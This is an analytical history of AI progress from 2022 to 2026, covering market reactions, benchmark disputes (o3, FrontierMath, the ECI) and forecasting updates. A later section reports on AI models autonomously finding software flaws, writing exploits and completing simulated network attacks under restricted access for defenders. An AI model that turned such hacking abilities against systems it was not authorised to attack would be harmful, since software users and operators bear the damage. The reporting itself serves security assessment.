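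The employees had months of experience with the model and knew it far better than the public did, but they still underestimated the number of users by a factor of at least ten. Later user counts are less certain. A widely repeated figure of 100 million after two months came from a company that estimates web traffic. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, found it less credible than the figure of more than 30 million that two people with knowledge of the numbers had given a reporter.

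The same news report said that OpenAI had released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged. Sebastian Mallaby is more specific in *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, writing that OpenAI hurried because of a rumour that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot. Anthropic had built one, but the rumour was false. His account is compatible with the one in Forbes, since the failure of the specialised tools could explain why OpenAI returned to the chatbot, and the rumour could explain the rush.

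### Google's response

In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had reassigned teams from research, trust and safety, and other departments to build AI products before the company's developer conference in May. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had given up their management roles in 2019 but joined meetings about the response that month. In January 2023 Brin reportedly asked for access to LaMDA's code, and by the summer he was regularly working in the office with Google's AI researchers.

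It is unclear who first called it a code red. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) attributes the declaration to Pichai, but Pichai said in a spring 2023 podcast interview that he had not issued one, though others at Google might have used the phrase in emails. The reassigned teams are better evidence than the phrase of how seriously Google took ChatGPT.

On 6 February 2023 Google announced a chatbot, Bard. *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023) described it as Google's answer to ChatGPT. The next day Microsoft presented a version of its search engine, Bing, that used OpenAI's technology. Nadella said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance" (Fortune, 2023).

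On 8 February reporters noticed a mistake in an advertisement for Bard. The chatbot had credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, but another telescope had taken one in 2004. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value that day. The fall probably also reflected doubts about Google's position in search, and the share price had recovered by May.

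Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March. On 20 April it announced that it would merge its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis. The new laboratory's main project was a family of models called Gemini, and Google released the first of them that December.

In October 2025, Pichai said that Google's chatbot had not been good enough to release in November 2022 and might have come out "a few months down the line" anyway, according to NDTV. He also said ChatGPT had excited him because he "knew the window had shifted", a remark that City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* also reports. People inside the company may remember the period differently, and a chief executive has obvious reasons to describe an emergency as an opportunity. But his public tone was similar in June 2023,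 when Fortune (2023) thought he was trying to show that Google saw the competition as a chess match and was not panicking.

### Beliefs about capability and demand

ChatGPT's quality should have changed Google researchers' beliefs about AI capability very little. They already had a fluent chatbot and models that roughly matched GPT-3.5 on broad tests. Whether or not they thought AI was advancing unusually fast, they would have expected a public chatbot from OpenAI to work about as well as ChatGPT did.

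Google had something to learn about the value of larger training runs, but better evidence than ChatGPT had been available for years. According to Mallaby, DeepMind underestimated the benefits of scale around 2019 and fell behind for a while as a result. GPT-3 was a good reason to reconsider in 2020. If ChatGPT finally persuaded Google's leaders to pool researchers and computing power for one large model, they made a sound decision late, prompted by an event only weakly related to the reasons for it.

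ChatGPT showed that a huge number of people would use a chatbot that often made things up. Google had good reason to doubt this beforehand, since people expect a search engine to be right. The newsletter *Sundar Pichai's 10-move restructuring playbook* quotes Pichai as saying that people were adopting the technology "faster than we had expected", which is a change of belief about customers. The launch was strong evidence about customers because OpenAI's own staff had not expected so many users either.

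The strategic case for reacting was also strong. Google earned about $162 billion from search advertising and related sources in 2022. Even a 5% chance of losing a fifth of that to chatbots would mean an expected loss of about $1.6 billion a year, enough to justify moving many engineers to a new project. Google's search revenue kept growing, to about $198 billion in 2024, but that doesn't show that the reaction was a mistake. Google was protecting itself against an unlikely but very large loss, and its response may have helped prevent it.

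This argument justifies having a good chatbot ready, but not every product that followed. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune found the dozens of AI features Google announced in May 2023 impressive but somewhat incremental, and thought many merely kept pace with competitors. Arvind Narayanan, a critic of GPT-4's exam scores, later wrote in a passage Willison quoted that Google and Microsoft had "shoved AI into everything in a panicked race" without asking which products would benefit.

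### What the hurry gained and cost

Google opened Bard to the public 111 days after ChatGPT's launch. If Pichai is right that Google would have released a chatbot within a few months anyway, the emergency brought the release forward by very little. The hurry may well have made the launch worse. ChatGPT made the same kind of mistake as Bard, but OpenAI was offering it as a free experiment and had warned users on the first day that it could give plausible but incorrect answers. Google had more to lose from the same error because it was advertising a new product and people trusted Google when they looked things up.

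The merger of the two laboratories probably mattered more than the rushed launch, because it let Google train its largest models in a single effort. By November 2025 Google had recovered, and Fortune (2025) quoted a description of it as "a sleeping giant that is now fully awake". The article pointed to Google's data, profits and computing infrastructure. Google had all of these before ChatGPT, so it would also have survived launching its chatbot later. Nobody can know whether the laboratories would have merged without the alarm. If not, the alarm was probably worth the embarrassment over Bard.

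ChatGPT's launch also created problems beyond Google. AI companies had previously been fairly cautious about releasing new models, and Mallaby argues that ChatGPT's popularity removed much of the incentive to go slowly. About five months after the launch, Hassabis told Mallaby that it was "wartime". Companies that released models more slowly than their rivals could now expect to lose users.

Three years later the roles were reversed. The Independent reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red in an internal memo on 1 December 2025 because rivals' advances threatened ChatGPT's lead. Google had released Gemini 3 two weeks before. According to LLMrefs' *OpenAI declares "code red" as Google catches up in AI race*, OpenAI uses yellow, orange and red for increasing levels of urgency, and ChatGPT was already at orange. In the memo, Altman encouraged staff to move temporarily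 to ChatGPT and put off work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and an assistant called Pulse. The aim was to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and better at adapting to its users.

The code red was again mostly a strategic reaction. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo, but it must have begun building the model well before, so the code red could have had only a small effect on it. Delaying advertising was costly for a company that, according to a forecast mentioned by The Independent, would still not be profitable in 2030, but the delay was short, and OpenAI announced advertising tests in January 2026. Google had responded to its own emergency by adding AI to dozens of products, while OpenAI put several projects aside to improve the product its users were most likely to leave.

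## Reasoning models, DeepSeek and the GPT-5 disappointment, 2024 to 2025

Between December 2024 and December 2025, opinion about AI changed direction several times. A record score on a set of puzzles convinced many people that AGI was close. A cheap Chinese model frightened investors, and the launch of GPT-5 convinced many observers that progress had stalled. By the end of the year, a coding model had convinced some of the same observers that progress was continuing. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from 143 to 155 over the same period, without comparable reversals.

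Much of this began with reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Users can often get better answers by paying for more computing power while the model is answering, whereas extra computing at that stage helped earlier models much less. OpenAI released the first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

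### The preview of o3

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced a successor, o3, and reported its results on two tests that earlier models had done badly on. It did not release the model at the time.

The first test, ARC-AGI, is a set of puzzles that François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorised answers are little help. Most people find the puzzles easy, but GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024. On 100 unpublished puzzles, o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with much more computing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called this a surprising step change and said that all intuitions about AI needed updating.

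To score 75.7%, o3 made six attempts at each puzzle, at a cost of about $26 per puzzle. Raising the score to 87.5% took 1,024 attempts and 172 times as much computing, at a cost of about $4,560 per puzzle. Both costs are ARC Prize's revised estimates. A person would solve a puzzle for about $5. A 172-fold increase in computing is about 7.4 doublings, so each doubling added only about 1.6 percentage points on average.

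Even the score from the cheaper run was far above anything a general-purpose language model had achieved. But OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public practice puzzles, and ARC Prize had not been able to test a version without that training. The benchmark was also close to saturated, since a combination of much cheaper programs from a public contest could already score 81% on a similar private set.

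The second test, FrontierMath, has hundreds of unpublished problems by expert mathematicians. A typical one takes a specialist several hours. Earlier models had solved less than 2% of them, and o3 solved a little over 25%, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch AI had created the benchmark, but OpenAI had paid for it, and their agreement prevented Epoch AI from disclosing this until the day OpenAI announced o3. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems didn't know about the funding. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI owned 300 problems and had the solutions to all but a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. So when OpenAI announced o3's score, nobody could compare it with o3's performance on problems whose answers OpenAI did not have.

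OpenAI's access to the answers is a reason to want a better test, but it isn't evidence that o3 had seen them. Epoch AI was later able to compare a newer model's results on problems where it might have had an unfair advantage with its results on held-out problems. That model, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved 52% of the former and 42% of the latter among the main problems, and 25% and 55% among the hardest. Neither difference was statistically significant, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

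FrontierMath scores were also hard to interpret for more ordinary reasons. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems in June 2026 because of errors, so some early models may have lost marks for correct answers. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that outsiders can't see most of the problems. If a model's score rose from 30% to 60%, they couldn't tell whether it had become much better at mathematics or had just solved more of the problems that turned out to need few ideas.

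### The o3 that customers got

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and confirmed that this was not the model it had shown in December. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3 scored 41% on ARC-AGI at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few for a fair score. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test, it scored under 3%. The released model used less computing power than the preview, was not trained directly on the puzzles, and was trained further for chat. Because all of these changed at once, it is impossible to say how much each one lowered the score.

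Epoch AI tested the released o3 on FrontierMath and got about 10%. According to a report carried by BusinessGhana, Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have got its higher score by using more computing power, better supporting software or a different selection of problems. OpenAI's December chart had also included a lower score that agreed with Epoch AI's result, but people remembered the 25%.

The April release therefore disappointed anyone who expected it to match the December scores, but people who concluded from the preview that reasoning models were a major advance were right. The released o3 ranked first of the 107 models Epoch AI was tracking, and Epoch AI's *o3* lists its time horizon as two hours, compared with 39 minutes for o1, which had come out four months earlier. The weakness o3 showed on ARC-AGI-2 was also temporary. By September 2026, OpenAI's Astra had scored 99.9% on the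 next version, ARC-AGI-3, in the organisers' own test, though Fortune (2026) notes that the set-up was favorable.

### DeepSeek and the $5.6 million figure

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. The chip maker Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value on 27 January, then the largest one-day loss by any company in US history. Many investors had heard that DeepSeek built its model for $5.6 million, and they reasoned that if a leading model cost so little, AI companies would need far fewer of Nvidia's chips.

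The figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the general-purpose model underneath R1:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per chip-hour ≈ $5.6 million.

DeepSeek said clearly that the $5.6 million figure covered only V3's final training run and left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also used an assumed rental price for chips, so it doesn't show what DeepSeek had spent on chips or staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced chips, worth around $1 billion. The figure also excluded the extra training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000.

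In an essay published two days after the crash, Amodei argued that V3's cost was close to what the trend predicted. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability fell about fourfold every year:

expected cost = earlier cost ÷ 4^(years since the earlier model)

Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before DeepSeek-V3, for what Dario Amodei called a few tens of millions of dollars. If the true figure was $25 million, an equally good model would have cost about $6 million a year later. Amodei thought V3 was not quite as good as Sonnet, and closer to American models seven to ten months older.

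Amodei ran a competing company, and his essay also argued for tighter limits on chip exports to China. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's costs, but Meta reported using 30.8 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024. That is 11 times as many as V3 used, on similar chips, yet V3 scores four points higher on the ECI. The two releases were five months apart, and a fourfold annual trend would explain less than a twofold saving over that time. V3 also scores higher than every American model released before September 2024, so on this index it was less than four months behind, though the margin of error is wide. DeepSeek seems to have been unusually efficient, more so than Amodei allowed, but far less so than comparing $5.6 million with a rival's whole budget would suggest.

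The investors' reasoning about chips was weak in any case. As Amodei argued, a lab that can train the same model for a quarter of the price will often spend the same money on a better one. The o3 preview had also just shown how much computing a reasoning model can use after training. Eight days after the crash, Alphabet said it would spend about $75 billion on capital investment in 2025, and in July Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

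DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure in December, a month before the panic. By 27 January, it had also released R1, and its free chatbot had reached the top of Apple's US download chart. R1 scores about three points below o1 on the ECI, so it didn't set a new record for capability. It was news because a Chinese company with restricted access to chips had come so close and was giving the result away.

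OpenAI reacted quickly. On 31 January it gave free users access to a reasoning model, o3-mini, and a week later it began to show them more of the model's reasoning, which R1 displayed in full. Sam Altman also said he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open weights, the practice of publishing a model's weights so that others can run and modify it. On 5 August, OpenAI released two open-weight language models called gpt-oss, its first since 2019.

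In Epoch AI's data, the larger gpt-oss model scores 140.7, one point more than R1 had scored in January and four points less than an open model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in July. Two days after gpt-oss, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scores 150, and kept its weights private. OpenAI had changed its policy on openness without releasing the weights of any model close to its best, so the change looks much more like a strategic reaction than a new belief about what AI could do.

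### Why GPT-5 disappointed people

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, and many people saw it as proof that progress was slowing. It was in fact almost exactly on trend. Between September 2024 and June 2025, five reasoning models had set successive records on the ECI. A straight line fitted to those five scores rises by about 14 points a year and reaches 150.5 on the day of GPT-5's release. GPT-5 scored 150.0, which put it about two weeks behind. (Nobody could have drawn exactly this line at the time, because the scores come from the index as it stood in September 2026.)

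The name probably caused much of the disappointment. People remembered GPT-4 as a huge improvement and expected another. GPT-5 is about 24 points above GPT-4 on the index, while GPT-4 is only about seven points above GPT-3.5 in Epoch AI's earlier data. But OpenAI had released o1 and o3 in the meantime, so people had already seen most of the improvement. For customers who had been using o3, the gain was about three points. If OpenAI had not released o1 and o3, the same GPT-5 might have amazed people.

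The launch also went badly. ChatGPT's new automatic system for choosing which version of GPT-5 should answer each question broke down on the first day, making the model seem much less capable than it was. OpenAI had also withdrawn GPT-4o, an older model that many users were fond of, and had to bring it back for paying customers within days. These product failures had little to do with how fast AI was advancing.

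Some specialists also became more cautious in their forecasts. At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a 25% probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and 50% by the start of 2033. After GPT-5, Greenblatt lowered these to 15% and 45%.

The first change takes the odds from 1:3 to 3:17, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.53. In other words, Greenblatt judged the evidence from 2025 to be about half as likely if full automation was coming before 2029 as if it wasn't. The implied ratio for 2033 is about 0.82, which corresponds to much weaker evidence. Of the ten percentage points that Greenblatt took from the period before 2029, five went to the next four years and five to later or never.

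The reasons had more to do with 2025 as a whole than with GPT-5. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024, but the data also fitted a single jump with o3 followed by a return to the older pace. Greenblatt had thought a much larger acceleration quite likely, and it hadn't happened. He gave a 25% chance that AI would complete month-long software tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, which would require horizons to double every 96 days.

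A reader objected that OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible, in which case it would be weak evidence about the limits of the technology. This objection is reasonable against anyone who changed their forecast because of GPT-5 alone, but weaker against Greenblatt, who had forecast an unusually fast year across the whole industry. An on-trend model should lower the confidence of someone who expected faster progress than the trend, but it shouldn't make someone who expected the trend to continue more pessimistic.

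### Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. The month before, Andrej Karpathy had called AI agents slop and predicted they would need another decade to work properly. By late December he was writing that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. According to Wiblin, tens of thousands of other programmers had a similar experience that month. They found they could give the model a substantial project and leave it to work without fully expecting it to go wrong in the first five minutes.

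Wiblin was then finishing a video about why AI experts had grown more pessimistic. The case had seemed good in October, when reasoning models did not seem to generalise as widely as people had hoped and agents were too unreliable to use. A popular series of interviews had also persuaded much of the industry that AI would first need some major new ability, such as continual learning (learning on the job). The mood reversed as he was wrapping up his research, and he later said the video might be the worst-timed thing he had ever published.

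As far as Wiblin could tell, there had been no progress on any of the supposed obstacles. The companies had used more data and computing, and had concentrated on reinforcement learning for programming. In his video, Wiblin had explained the experts' mood, but he could not tell how long it would last. That mood was based on arguments that certain advances were necessary, and at least for programming those arguments turned out to be wrong.

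Greenblatt changed direction as well. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written that autumn, Greenblatt had given Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 only about a 6% chance, mainly because it would require progress far above the trend. Then in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; SWE means software engineering), Greenblatt raised the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from 15% to a little under 30%. Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both beaten Greenblatt's expectations, and Opus 4.6 beat them again in February, even though they were higher by then. A single such model would not have justified much of a change, since some models are bound to beat expectations.

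Going from 15% to 30% implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. Multiplied by the earlier 0.53, that gives about 1.3 for the whole period since the start of 2025, enough to raise a forecast from 25% to 30%. The two revisions mostly cancelled out, so someone who had ignored the news for over a year and kept the original 25% would have ended up close to where Greenblatt did. Neither revision was necessarily a mistake, because a calibrated forecaster should sometimes move down and then up again.

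### The same events on the index

Epoch AI's scores run from about 119 for GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to 126 for GPT-4 a year later. The record then hardly moved until early 2024 and reached 130 that June. After the first reasoning models it climbed much faster, to 143 in December 2024 and 155 in December 2025. Epoch AI fits a slope of 6 points a year to the record-setting models without reasoning and 14 to those with it. The second line gives a way to compare the four models that changed people's minds:

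| Model | Released | ECI score | Trend on that day | Distance from trend | Common reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 142.3 | 2 months behind | Alarm |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 | 1 month ahead | Excitement, mostly at the December preview |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | On trend | Disappointment |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 154.3 | 4 months behind | Astonishment |

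GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 have nearly the same score, yet people concluded from GPT-5 that AI had stalled and from Opus 4.5 that it was advancing rapidly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored three points higher than Opus 4.5 six days earlier, but it changed programmers' opinions far less.

The trend line calls for some caution because Epoch AI fitted it afterwards to many of the same models, which were therefore bound to lie fairly near it. GPT-5 scores exactly 150 only because Epoch AI uses it to fix the scale. The timing of the acceleration is also uncertain. An earlier analysis, which went back to 2021, dated it to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a clear acceleration in three of four measures, but all three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and companies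 have concentrated their training.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a more basic criticism. The distances between ECI scores depend on the assumptions of the statistical model, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not represent the same amount of progress as a rise from 140 to 150. Companies also train with benchmarks in mind, which could make ECI scores and time horizons both rise faster even if general ability did not. If so, the claim that AI began to advance more than twice as fast in 2024 would be wrong. Even then, the scores showed nothing like the collapse and recovery of confidence in the second half of 2025.

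### Whether programmers noticed something the index didn't

Programmers may have been carried along by each other's enthusiasm, or Opus 4.5 may have crossed a threshold of usefulness. An agent that fails at one step of a long task may ruin the rest. If a task has 100 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, its chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the error rate per step halves to 0.5%, that chance rises to 61%.

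Now suppose the task would take a programmer five hours, and that giving the agent instructions and checking its work takes two hours whether or not it succeeds. Delegating the task saves, on average,

5 × (chance of success) − 2 hours.

The programmer loses about ten minutes by using the agent at 37% and saves about an hour at 61%. So a steady improvement can turn a tool that wastes time into one that saves it, even though a broad index would show only another small step. Many people with similar work would discover the change in the same few weeks.

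Time horizons fit this explanation better than the ECI does, because they mostly measure software work. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, the highest it had published and about twice its first estimate for GPT-5. But the 95% interval ran from under two hours to more than 20 hours. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger set of tasks, and most of the new figures fell within the old intervals. In March, METR (2026) described the correction of a modelling mistake that had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Opus 4.5 was probably a real improvement on GPT-5 at long programming tasks, but these measurements were too imprecise to reveal a threshold.

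On big software projects whose results are easy to check, models' time horizons seemed to Greenblatt to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, where Greenblatt had expected a factor of four. An agent can write tests for such a project, run them, and keep fixing whatever fails, so an early mistake no longer ruins the result. With this method, Greenblatt got agents to do what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work on each of two projects, though the code was of low quality. The only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration is based on the machine-learning tasks in WeirdML and allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, so it is a poor test of an agent that succeeds by trying repeatedly.

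Chip rental prices are also evidence that more than enthusiasm was involved. According to Wiblin, the price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip that dates from 2022, rose by 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, even though better chips were available and the world's supply of AI computing was roughly tripling each year. Enthusiasm alone can drive a month of social media posts, but it is less likely to keep companies paying more for old chips. The programmers who changed their minds in December had probably noticed a real change in what they could delegate, while those who had decided in August that progress was over had much less evidence.

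## Hacking ability and the decisions to restrict and slow AI, 2026

The agents that programmers began to trust with long projects in late 2025 were also getting better at finding bugs in other people's software. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. Both sides had some of the facts right, partly because they were discussing different skills and different versions of the model.

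### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws that developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video program FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. The developers of both programs had already fixed these two flaws.

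Attackers could use the same abilities, so Anthropic gave defenders access first. Under Project Glasswing, it opened the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million in free usage. Anthropic said in the model's system card, a technical report on its abilities and risks, that its safety policy had not required the restriction and that it still rated the risk of catastrophe as low.

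A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising it, and could make the same claim about a model only moderately better than the last one. The repaired flaws were better evidence than the company's claim because outsiders could check them.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview and published its results, and the country's National Cyber Security Centre advised on using AI to find flaws. Anthropic was already discussing the model with US officials. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on several hacking tests, and put money into its own defensive programme, Daybreak. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and the company said checking and fixing them had become the slow part. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more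 organisations would get access. A week later, Anthropic gave Glasswing members a successor, Mythos 5, and released the same model to everyone as Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards. Anthropic had kept models of this class from the public for about two months.

### Writing exploits and finding flaws

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code or input that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the two skills separately and reached a different conclusion about each.

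Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one scale, using a version of the method behind its general index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. Even the low end of the Mythos interval is well above the trend, so the improvement was very probably real. The two intervals overlap, so the gap between the models is less certain.

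Mythos Preview was much better than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, at exploiting an old version of the Firefox browser, but a count of successful trials greatly overstates the gain. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably across 250 trials, but almost every success depended on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed both and ran the test again, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. In all, it exploited four different flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

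Epoch AI had no good benchmark for finding flaws, so it counted the serious ones that 21 large organisations had reported. The number was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also brought a surge of spending, and

flaws found = money spent × flaws found per dollar.

A rise of 262% means 3.6 times as many flaws. A better model could have caused that, but so could the old models with 3.6 times the budget, if the number of flaws found grew in proportion to spending. Without the spending figures, the count doesn't show which explanation is right.

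Tests on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, gave a cleaner comparison between Mythos Preview and earlier AI tools. Curl's code is among the most heavily checked in the world, and its developers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools. If those tools had been poor, they would probably have left more for Mythos Preview to find, so the result is good evidence that AI could already find flaws well. It is much weaker evidence about how the tools would compare on ordinary software that nobody has scanned, where a better model would have more to find.

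Other users were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though it found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in this area probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. Saving time on false alarms and minor flaws was valuable by May, when people were finding flaws faster than they could check them.

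### Two versions and saturated tests

Some sceptics said that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, which was true of the version evaluators had tested. That version came from partway through the model's development, and Glasswing members received a stronger one in April.

AISI tested both. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers the early version, which succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks that no model could do before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company's computer network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. A second simulation, based on an industrial system, defeated the early version. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds the results for the newer version and for GPT-5.5:

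| Model | Completed the company network attack | Completed the industrial attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

Ten attempts is a small sample. Two equally good models, each with a 45% chance of success on each attempt, would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The industrial attack strengthens the case for a real difference, because no other model had completed it.

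The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the tests didn't penalize the models for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Saturated benchmarks added to the confusion. Mythos Preview solved every problem that Anthropic gave it from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is nearly saturated too, because unclear instructions can make a model lose points even when it breaks the software. Anthropic later dropped the test for that reason. On tests like these, GPT-5.5 could look almost equal to a much stronger model. The gap became visible on harder benchmarks that came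 out soon afterwards.

### How fast hacking ability was growing

AISI also estimates time horizons for hacking, meaning the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. So AISI had noticed faster progress two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

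By the newer estimate, from February, a model with twice the predicted horizon is less than five months ahead of trend, instead of eight. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did substantially better than even this faster trend predicted. AISI could not say by how much, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also couldn't tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of an even faster trend. The February estimate seems fairly solid. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of the earlier models is left out, and METR's data on general software tasks give 4.2 months.

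### The jump in Anthropic's general index

Anthropic's internal index of general ability, which jumped with Mythos Preview, offers more evidence on that question because the company has published scores for several later models. Before Mythos Preview, the index had been rising by about 13.6 points a year. By Anthropic's figures, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months ahead of it. The company also compared the slope before and after an earlier model, and found that progress had sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3 depending on which model it chose, a range that fits either a modest or a dramatic acceleration.

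The next two models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, returned to the earlier trend. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz took this as a sign that Mythos Preview was ahead because it was larger, much as Wiblin had suspected. Anthropic attributed the jump mainly to specific discoveries its researchers had made without much help from AI, but did not publish the details. If size was the reason, the Opus models were a poor test of whether the jump would last, since they belong to a different size class.

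Mythos 5 was a better test of whether progress was still accelerating. Anthropic gave it 161.3 points, 2.4 more than the best version of Mythos Preview. At the old rate, the gain over the two months between them would have been about 2.3 points. Each score is uncertain by about four points, so the close match is partly luck, but there was no sign of further acceleration. The rate of progress had returned to normal, and the Mythos models kept the lead they had gained in April.

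Then Opus 5 became the first Opus model to score above the old line. Anthropic did not think progress had sped up again, but called the evidence inconclusive. Mythos 5.1 scored almost the same and was roughly on the trend Anthropic had seen since Mythos Preview.

### Danger and the trend

Critics of the Glasswing decision often argued about whether Mythos Preview was a leap. The answer matters for forecasts but much less for whether to release the model, because a model exactly on trend can still be the first one able to do serious harm. Epoch AI questioned part of Anthropic's claim but still expected that making these abilities widely available would force software companies to fix flaws much faster or face a big increase in successful attacks.

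Anthropic estimated that cybercrime might cost the world around $500 billion a year. Suppose that an immediate public release had raised this by 1% for the two months before Fable 5 came out. The extra damage would have been

$500 billion × 1% × 2/12 ≈ $800 million.

The figure is the same whether the model is seven months ahead of trend or not ahead at all, but it depends heavily on the assumed 1%. Someone who expects an increase of only 0.01% would get about $8 million, which could easily be less than what the delay cost customers and Anthropic. The launch of GPT-5.5 is evidence for a lower figure, since the model was close to Mythos Preview on several tests and no disaster followed. But GPT-5.5 was weaker at exploits, and attackers may need months to make full use of a new tool.

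The trend helps determine how long a restriction can be useful. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead, developers who kept up with the trend would match it by about November 2026. The skill soon spread among Anthropic's own models. On ExploitBench, which uses real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, Mythos 5 wrote 132 complete exploits and Opus 4.8 wrote 2. Opus 5 wrote 99, although Anthropic had not deliberately trained it for hacking. Ordinary improvement had given a general-use model most of the ability, and Anthropic was relying on filters to block harmful requests. Restricting Mythos Preview was therefore worthwhile mainly if defenders used the extra months well. The ten thousand flaws they found by May suggest that they did, at least until fixing the flaws became the bottleneck.

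### The Hugging Face incident and the case for slowing down

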